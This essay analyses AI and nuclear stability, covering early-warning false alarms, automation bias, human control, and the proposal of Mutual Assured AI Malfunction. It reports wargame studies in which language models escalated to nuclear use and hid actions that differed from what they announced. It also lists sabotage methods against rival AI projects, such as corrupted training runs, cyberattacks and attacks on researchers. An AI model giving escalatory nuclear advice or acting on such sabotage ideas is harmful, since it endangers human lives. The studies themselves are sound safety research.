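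On this evidence, a deliberate disarming strike against the United States or Russia is very unlikely for at least the next decade, though China's forces are less secure. Fear of such a strike could do harm much sooner. In 2018 the research organisation RAND warned that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to combine data on enemy missiles could undermine a state's sense of security (reported in Government Executive, 2018). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how nuclear powers afraid of losing their weapons would move towards hair-trigger alert and take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Governments are also building systems that add to this fear. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese network of sensors from the seabed to space. An American admiral has to take this network seriously even if Sanchez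 is right about its limits.

### Shields, smaller strikes and a larger French arsenal

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by strengthening deterrence. In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States, now called Golden Dome. The order's stated aims were to deter and defend against any foreign aerial attack and to protect the country's ability to retaliate. Both aims are understandable for a government whose rivals are adding missiles.

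Missile defence is very hard to engineer. A defender has less than half an hour to detect a long-range missile, tell its warheads from decoys and hit warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help with tracking and with recognising decoys, but it would need realistic data on enemy decoys, which an enemy can hide or falsify. Winter-Levy mentions a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb, such as an underwater drone or a smuggled device.

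China worries that the United States could strike first and then use its missile shield to stop the surviving warheads. Suppose 30 Chinese warheads survived, and the United States fired two interceptors at each, with an 80 per cent chance of success per shot. Each warhead would have a 4 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 29 per cent. An American president should find those odds appalling, but they may not reassure a Chinese planner, who has to allow for better interceptors and fewer surviving warheads. The obvious remedy is to build more warheads. Beijing already calls Golden Dome a pursuit of "absolute security". CSIS suggests spending the same money on short-range interceptors around American missile silos, which would be less alarming because they would protect retaliation without protecting cities, and so would not weaken China's deterrent.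 This would fit Schelling and Halperin's idea of arms control.

The second American response is to seek limited nuclear options that would make its threats more credible. If China used one small nuclear weapon against a fleet near Taiwan, an American threat to destroy Chinese cities in return might not be believable, because China could destroy American cities too. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of war for policy, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" with a chance of keeping escalation under control. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) calls for stronger regional nuclear forces for the same reason, and cites an exercise in which a conventional war over Taiwan could lead to a limited nuclear one. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) adds that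 China is deploying regional missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

Limited nuclear options may make a threat more believable, but they work only if the enemy recognises the limit. A Chinese commander who sees a nuclear missile coming cannot know whether more will follow. Missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads add to the danger, because an American attack on what looked like conventional launchers could destroy part of China's nuclear force. Better AI surveillance would make such attacks easier to carry out but would not make their purpose clearer. Palme's doubts about whether leaders could keep a nuclear war limited apply fully here.

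In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. A small nuclear power that offers to protect its neighbours has a reason to want more weapons, because it must convince an enemy that it would accept enormous risks to defend someone else's territory. Russia may respond by aiming more weapons at France, or at any country that helps with the policy. Larger French forces would also make it harder to leave France out of future arms talks, and Moscow has long wanted France to be included.

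### One word, several meanings

These policies may deter or provoke, depending partly on how the other side understands deterrence. American theorists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means forcing an opponent to stop or reverse something it is already doing. The Chinese term usually translated as deterrence, *weishe*, covers both. Beijing can therefore describe military exercises around Taiwan as deterring independence, while Washington sees them as an attempt to coerce the island.

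China and the United States also differ on how much nuclear force is enough. According to CSIS, Chinese strategists seek "asymmetric strategic stability", in which a smaller force suffices as long as part of it can survive a full nuclear attack and retaliate. That fits China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States makes no such promise, partly because it has promised to protect allies, and it wants options between surrender and all-out war. Measures that American officials think make their promises to Japan believable can look from Beijing like preparation to fight and win a nuclear war.

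Russia has a third conception of deterrence. Zatsepina describes its "strategic deterrence" as a continuous effort, in peace and war, that combines military and non-military measures and can include the use of force. In American theory, the use of force means deterrence has failed.

An AI system that advises on a crisis will reflect some version of these ideas, through its training data, its instructions or the labels its designers chose. Suppose China moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons during a dispute over Taiwan. In Chinese thinking, this makes retaliation more secure and waiting safer, but an American system that treated dispersal as a step towards launching could report that an attack was likely. Similarly, if the United States sent a few regional nuclear weapons to Asia to reassure its allies, a Chinese system that treated any American nuclear move as aimed at China's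 deterrent could report preparations for a disarming strike. Both systems would be working as their designers intended, and a person who checked the output might make the same assumptions.

Zatsepina develops this argument for Russia and the West, and presents it as conceptual because little is known about how any nuclear power uses AI in such decisions. The closest thing to a test comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival nuclear states. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, such as threats and limited strikes. This rate is weak evidence about how real governments would behave, because the models faced no real losses. One misunderstanding between them is more instructive. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned in one game that nuclear signalling would show resolve without provoking an immediate response,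 but its opponents had already concluded that they could safely escalate, because they misread the restraint it had meant as a sign of steadiness.

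## False alarms, machine advice and human control of nuclear decisions

In those games, each player saw correctly what the other had done, but a real government may have to respond to a warning of an attack that is not happening. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and soon after that four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

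He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently registered on the satellite's sensors as missile exhaust. Petrov could not have known this, but he reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the warning system, which had only recently entered service, and ground radars had detected nothing. He later said he had never been certain. The timing made the false alarm more dangerous, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and Moscow expected new American missiles in Europe before the end of the year.

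Su and colleagues cite the incident as an example of what can go wrong with an immature or poorly tested warning system. Petrov did not control any missiles, and more senior officers might have dismissed the alarm without him, so the incident's importance is easy to exaggerate. Still, it shows how a nuclear war could begin even though neither side wants one. One government mistakes a fault for an attack and puts its forces on alert. The other sees the alert but does not know about the fault, so it puts its own forces on alert, which seems to confirm the first government's fear. The threat of retaliation then gives both governments a reason to act quickly.

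### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the days without one, or about once in three years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day, before anyone looks at the system, is 1 in 100,000. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1 per cent, because false alarms are about 100 times as frequent as real attacks.

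The reason is that days without an attack are so much more common. In 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 999 of them. On the other 99,999,000 days it would raise 99,999 false alarms. Only 999 of the 100,998 alarms would be real. As a formula, where a is the prior chance of attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

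a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Nobody knows the true values, but the formula shows which changes matter. Each row below changes one thing about the example.

| Change | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% of days | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.001% of days | 50% |
| A crisis raises the prior chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
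| A second, independent system of the same quality also raises an alarm | 91% |
| A second system also raises an alarm, but it repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 2% |

Improving detection hardly helps, because the system already detects nearly every attack. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, and so does adding a second system. The benefit of a second system explains the American rule of two independent sources, but nearly all of that benefit disappears if both systems tend to make the same mistakes.

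The crisis row is the most relevant to common security. An alarm that officers could reasonably dismiss in a quiet year is as likely to be real as false when war already seems possible, even with the same equipment. Anything that makes an attack less likely, including a rival's efforts to reassure, therefore also makes a false alarm easier to recognise. A supporter of deterrence would object that a rival planning a surprise attack would want its victim to think this way. The best protection against that is a secure second strike, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack can more safely doubt an alarm.

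### What AI can do for early warning

AI could reduce false alarms by learning to tell missile exhaust from sunlight on clouds, forest fires or satellite launches. It could also sort through data from many sensors faster than human analysts. Su and colleagues note that this might give leaders more time to respond.

Proving that such a system works is difficult because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack and there have been few nuclear crises. Developers have to rely on tests, simulations and guesses about how an enemy would behave. Even the false-alarm rate, which engineers can observe in peacetime, takes a long time to measure. If a system runs for 3,000 days without a false alarm, its owners can be 95 per cent confident that the daily rate is below 0.1 per cent. To be equally confident of a rate below 0.001 per cent, they would need 300,000 days without one, which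 is more than 800 years. Simulated data can shorten the wait, but only if the simulation includes the conditions that would cause the next false alarm, and Oko's designers had presumably not planned for the sunlight that caused its false alarm.

Faster analysis also does not always give a leader more time to decide. A military that saves three minutes on processing can give them to the president, or it can plan to launch three minutes sooner. Some governments already have very little time. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which had AI-based guidance, at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. No leader can deliberate in 45 seconds, so Pakistan has a strong incentive to automate its assessment.

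Fear of missing an attack also increases the danger from false alarms. A government worried about stealthy or very fast weapons may make its warning system more sensitive and connect it more directly to its forces. A more sensitive system produces more false alarms, and a more direct connection leaves fewer people able to notice them.

AI can also give separate systems the same weakness. If one company's model interprets both the satellite images and the radar returns, a flaw in that model could make both systems raise a false alarm at once, as in the last row of the table. An enemy could cause this deliberately by corrupting the training data. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe another method, the adversarial example, an input crafted so that a trained model reliably misreads it. By then, researchers had studied the problem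 for years without finding a robust solution.

War can remove the second source of warning. Ukrainian drones, some guided by AI, damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine had good reasons to attack Russia's military, but a Russian officer in Petrov's position would now have less radar coverage to check a satellite's report against.

### How officers use machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow its bad advice. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner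 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

A rule telling officers to distrust computers would therefore be as dangerous as one telling them to obey. Officers need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, which becomes harder as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

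A more accurate machine can increase the overall risk if the officer checking it trusts it too much. Suppose a system gives wrong advice once in 1,000 cases and an alert officer catches nine out of ten mistakes, so a mistake gets through in one case in 10,000. A new version errs a fifth as often, once in 5,000 cases, but the officer has come to trust it and catches only three mistakes out of ten. A mistake now gets through in about one case in 7,100, a 40 per cent increase in risk.

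Training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target-identification task. The cadets made an initial judgement, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. They showed less automation bias, and better-calibrated trust in the algorithm, than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task.

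This evidence is encouraging but limited. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit, with no lives at stake. The comparison also cannot show whether the academy's teaching made the difference or whether West Point attracts people who are already careful. Presidents and their senior advisers need this skill most, and they may have had no such training.

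Before 2026, an American corps using Maven Smart System, a targeting tool that combines data from many sources, needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. That leaves far fewer people who might notice a wrong target. The corps was doing conventional targeting, and there is no public evidence that any nuclear command has cut its staff in this way. If one did, it should keep some people whose job is to look for reasons to doubt the system.

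### Defining human control

Human control of a military decision means that a person, and not a machine, makes the decision and has a real ability to refuse. Most governments will accept the part about a person deciding. The harder part is the ability to refuse, which requires four things:

1. The action cannot go ahead until the person approves it.
2. The person can get enough information, from sources other than the recommendation itself, to discover that it is wrong.
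3. The person has time to use that information.
4. The person has the authority to say no, and saying no leaves an option they could live with.

Governments discussing autonomous conventional weapons at the United Nations have named similar requirements. According to Su and colleagues, a 2024 UN report stated that operators should be able to exercise judgement, limit the system's targets and tasks, limit how long and over what area it operates, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off.

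The common phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are less exact. A person in the loop usually has to approve an action before the machine takes it, while a person on the loop watches and can step in to stop it. But someone in the loop who must press a button within five seconds has little control, and someone on the loop may have a good deal if the machine works slowly. For nuclear use, relying on a person to stop a launch in time would be reckless, because the launch would go ahead if the officer were distracted or disconnected.

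The most demanding official wording comes from a 2022 paper in which Britain, France and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, which the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi did not mention. In the same 2022 paper, the three governments endorsed procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis. Together, the two commitments come close to the definition above.

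States have not agreed on a definition of human control. In talks on autonomous conventional weapons, Russia has rejected attempts to define "meaningful" control or to specify degrees of human involvement, while the United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", which is reassuring, although "currently" implies that this could change. Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons dislike the principle of human control because they fear that it makes a nuclear attack sound acceptable as long as a human orders it. Their concern about the language is reasonable, but accidental launches by machines are still worth preventing even though people can also make bad decisions.

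### Hard cases

If a system reports an incoming attack and recommends retaliation, and the president approves within two minutes, the government can truthfully say that a human decided. But the president's control depends on what other information and options are available. If advisers can report the radar and satellite data separately, and the country's submarines would survive an attack, the president can refuse and wait. If the only evidence is a confidence score, and everyone in the conference believes that waiting means losing the whole arsenal, the president has hardly any control.

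Two minutes may be too short to decide on launching missiles that nobody can recall, but a president can refuse within seconds and reconsider later. A sensible rule would therefore require much more time and evidence for a launch than for a decision to wait. It would also require the system to present arguments against its own recommendation, such as Petrov's observation that five missiles made no sense as a first strike. Governments can test whether leaders' approval works as a safeguard by secretly feeding the system false data during exercises and counting how often leaders reject its recommendations.

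**AI that filters what the leader sees.** Suppose an AI makes no recommendation but chooses which 20 of 50,000 reports reach the president. Even with full authority and plenty of time, the president may decide wrongly because the AI left out a report that would have changed the decision. Human aides have always filtered information, sometimes badly, so filtering by itself cannot violate human control. But an aide can explain why they left out a report, and rival aides may bring it in anyway. With some AI models, even the developers cannot explain how the data led to the conclusion.

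Petrov could see that the satellites showed missiles while the radars did not. A filter that combined both into one figure, such as an 80 per cent chance of attack, would have hidden the disagreement that helped him conclude correctly that the alarm was false. Human control in this case requires that disagreements between sensors stay visible, and that someone outside the system can search the data it discarded. The promise by Britain, France and the United States seems to cover such filters. Taken literally, it might also cover all software that cleans up a radar signal, so those governments would need to say which filters count as "critical".

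An American defensive AI could detect an intrusion and automatically disable the server it came from. That server might belong to the Chinese armed forces and, unknown to the Americans, also carry messages for China's nuclear units. Avin and Amadae point out that the attacker may consider such an action conventional while the victim sees it as an attack on its nuclear capability.

Even if the US and Chinese presidents keep control of their nuclear weapons, a machine could take an action that no human decided on and that could lead one of them to use those weapons. A definition of human control limited to launch decisions would not cover this case. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposed that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks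 on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

These proposals are sensible, but a rule against attacking nuclear command systems works only if the software can identify those systems, and in this example it cannot. An operator may also regard the response as defence rather than an attack. A simpler rule would let automatic defences take any action inside their owner's networks, such as blocking traffic or disconnecting machines, but require a person's approval for any action on someone else's. This would slow responses to criminals and spies, but the delay seems worthwhile for military networks,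 where a mistake could reach the other side's nuclear forces.

### Language models in simulated crises

A leader might one day ask a language model for options in a crisis, so researchers have begun to test what such models recommend. In an influential early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models that are now several generations old run invented nations in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models in that study escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

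Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

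At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war. Under this rule, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the model that had made the move was informed that the change was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

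The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them, but with a deadline it won three-quarters of its games and used the weapons in all of them. An official who had tested the model only in slow crises would have badly misjudged how it behaves when time is short.

These results partly reflect the simulation's rules, which rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and enough territory won the game. There were also few games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, whose other features may have affected the results.

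Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test in which the models had no game to win. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

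The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may not be bias, because the two countries have different doctrines and conventional forces.

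Nuclear use was nearly universal in one study and rare in the other partly because of how each scored it and partly because of the length of the games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a game would have a 47 per cent chance of including it at least once. Judging an adviser by its answers to single questions may therefore understate the danger it poses over a long crisis.

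The language a model works in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a board-game-like conflict in which they could destroy an opponent who could not retaliate. The study tested three scenarios in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and a strike was pointless, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, the figures were 93 and 17 per cent. In a follow-up test with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launches from 93 to 37 per cent. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

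The set-up was extreme, because the instructions described a leadership that expected to win and did not mention civilians. The finding still matters for allies, because American and Japanese officials could give the same model the same facts in their own languages and receive different advice without knowing why.

### From simulations to real decisions

None of these studies shows how likely a real government would be to use nuclear weapons. The models faced no consequences and had no staff, allies or public to answer to. A real leader can ask for more information or send a private message, while the models in the largest study had to choose from a short list. That list made them look less cooperative than they were. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of the arms-control questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional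 cooperation each time.

Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to their scenarios, so nobody knows whether experts would agree with one another, or with themselves a week later, more often than the models did. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis, with no nuclear options available. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affected them significantly. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that models always give more aggressive advice than experts.

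The most important case is a person who decides with a model's help, and even a good comparison of people with models would leave it out. An experienced official might ignore a wild suggestion, or might see a nuclear threat as more normal after reading it in a list of options. The study of West Point cadets comes closer to this case, but it concerned identifying targets rather than escalation.

Simulations can reveal a model's faults before a crisis. A government that knows its model changes its answer on a quarter of the questions can ask each question many times and show officials how the answers differ. It can also test the model with deadlines and in other languages, and refuse to use it if the advice changes for no good reason. Passing these tests would not prove that the model is safe. In the largest study, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear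 use most often.

### The reply from deterrence

Supporters of deterrence can accept nearly all of this and still favour more AI around nuclear forces. Age does not make the existing systems safe, and a human crew shot down the Iranian airliner. If AI reduced false alarms a hundredfold, the alarm in the earlier example would be fifty times as likely to be real, and officers would face far fewer false alarms. With better decision support, a president could also see that enough weapons would survive an attack to make waiting possible. An attacker who knew that the victim had clear warning and reliable communications would have less hope of escaping retaliation.

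This argument is strong, and common security supports much of it, because either side's mistake could destroy the other. An American president should want Chinese satellites to distinguish sunlight on clouds from a missile launch. The argument is weaker in assuming that armed forces will use better information to take more time over decisions. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that the military effects of AI depend on organisations more than on any single model. For example, one country could use warning software to wait for confirmation of an attack, while another could use the same software to launch before the first explosion.

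Some deterrence theory also provides a reason to limit human control. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because it is harder for a human to back down. This makes sense if the only concern is retaliating for a real attack, but the system would also retaliate after a false alarm, and the enemy could not prevent that by refraining from attack. A government whose forces can survive an attack can make its threat credible while keeping the option not to retaliate.

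## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme

In March 2025 three Americans published *Superintelligence Strategy*: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence alone. A state would watch its rival's project and disable it if it came close to succeeding. If both sides can do this and both know it, neither has much reason to try building superintelligence alone. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a response to an attack, MAIM threatens action before any attack comes.

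They forecast that states will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats a "threat of sabotage" as a possible default, and notes that states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology. They also recommended that governments keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and make the arrangement more stable, because an unrestrained race would be worse. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the result would be a disaster.

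### The five premises

The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. A state that gets far enough ahead in AI could gain a decisive advantage.
2. Its rivals will see this coming in time.
3. They are able to disable the leading project.
4. The leader believes that they would do it.
5. If they do, the leader backs down or keeps its retaliation limited.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "decisive advantage" to mean the ability to get one's way in every area of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. The usual route to it is what Hendrycks et al. call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. Rivals would have reason to fear a recursion even if they trusted the leader's intentions, because the leader might lose control of the result.

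The case that rivals could see and disable such a project relies on its size. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. They also describe security at most AI companies as lax and the supply of advanced chips as easy to interrupt. They consider the threat credible because they expect governments to go to great lengths to avoid domination by a rival.

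Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) turns the argument into a rough forecast. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These inputs are one person's guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three would still be only 51 per cent.

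### From spying to missile strikes

The proposal describes an escalation ladder that starts with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. Open cyberattacks follow, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting low lets the threatening state show its alarm and gives the other side several chances to stop.

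Other writers have suggested further methods. Delaney's include paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States so that its electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the country. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expects armed forces to keep lists of data centres as they once kept lists of airfields and missile silos. It also suggests that foreign propaganda could stir up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects that supply them.

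To keep these threats from escalating, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell one another which kinds of AI project they would attack, and to keep talking as the technology changes. They also want countries to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them. They think countries should, over time, accept inspections, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a shopping assistant.

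MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) expresses doubt that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Attacks on the grid may also achieve less than intended. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

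Suppose the leader loses three months of work a year to covert attacks. A project that would have taken two years would take two years and eight months. That delay matters if the rival is six months behind, but hardly matters if the rival is three years behind. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other, and both sides have continued more slowly.

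### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | One state building superintelligence alone |
| When a state carries out the threat | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar can usually detect a large attack | Rivals must judge what a research project is for |
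| What the target loses | Its cities | A project, at least at first |
| How long the damage lasts | Generations | Months or years, unless the attacks continue |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction by building first strikes into the system. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the comparison only as a teaching aid. In their view, MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on certainty about who carried out an attack, because the leading state only has to expect that someone will disrupt its project.

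They compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not destroy American cities. A better comparison may be China in 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme before it had tested a bomb, but decided against it. Scholars call such an attack preventive, because it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an imminent attack by the rival. Preventive attacks are harder to justify because the danger is further off and less certain.

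Deterrence is also harder under MAIM than with nuclear weapons because the enormous quantity is the gain from racing rather than the damage threatened. If superintelligence were worth 100 times what the project cost, and sabotage could destroy only the project, racing would be worthwhile with any chance of success above 1 per cent. Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and a third colleague at RAND raised the related difficulty that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. MIRI concludes that a threat strong enough to deter would have to include wider attacks, which are far more likely to start a war.

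Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money and time on protection, and might choose slower and safer methods if rivals singled out automated research for attack. This is a good argument that the threat would delay the state, but a weaker one that it would make the state give up.

### Objections and replies

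**Red lines.** Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, but companies are automating research gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. If machines did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research this year and 70 per cent the next, it would be unclear when a rival should attack. Lonergan doubts that a government can make a clear threat about a system nobody can yet describe. She thinks it may be easier to deter particular military uses of AI than its development.

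The reply is that vague threats can work too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia cannot know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot, and is probably more careful as a result. In both examples, though, everyone can tell whether the grid is down or an aircraft has crossed the border, and only the response is uncertain. With automated research, a rival may not know whether the forbidden activity has taken place. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would be easier to monitor, but it would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

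**Hidden and dispersed computing.** Developers could spread training over many sites or move it underground, and better algorithms could reduce the hardware they need. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing than its American competitors. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

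Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protection would slow the leader down, and that a state which hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The first point is sound, but the second overlooks the ordinary reasons for good security, since any company with a model worth billions of dollars wants to keep thieves out. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects became very hard to hack, MAIM would depend entirely on threats to bomb them. Delaney accordingly lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour. Weaker security would conflict with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

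**Unequal vulnerability.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that the arrangement can be stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects well enough. China probably has the advantage on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, because American companies are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, but it is at a disadvantage on the higher rungs. Delaney notes that American ships and bombers can launch conventional missiles at targets in China, whereas China apparently cannot fire a long-range missile at the United States that Americans would know was not nuclear.

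Russia is a harder case because it has no leading AI project for anyone to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that such a country might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A defender of the proposal, replying to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggests counting theft as a form of sabotage, since copying a model narrows the gap without destroying anything. Theft would be the least violent option, but a country short of advanced chips might not be able to run enough copies to keep up.

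**Escalation to war.** The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think that Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, which would make their threat of sabotage unbelievable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from the AI race and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine. But a government that adopts the doctrine has to prepare for it by placing malicious code in the other side's networks and drawing up target lists. Its rival will find those preparations alarming even if the doctrine is meant to promote stability.

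Some analysts doubt that superintelligence would give one country a decisive lead. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still take time to build. Wildeford and Delaney add that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could steal American models, and that nuclear powers could probably protect enough weapons to retaliate.

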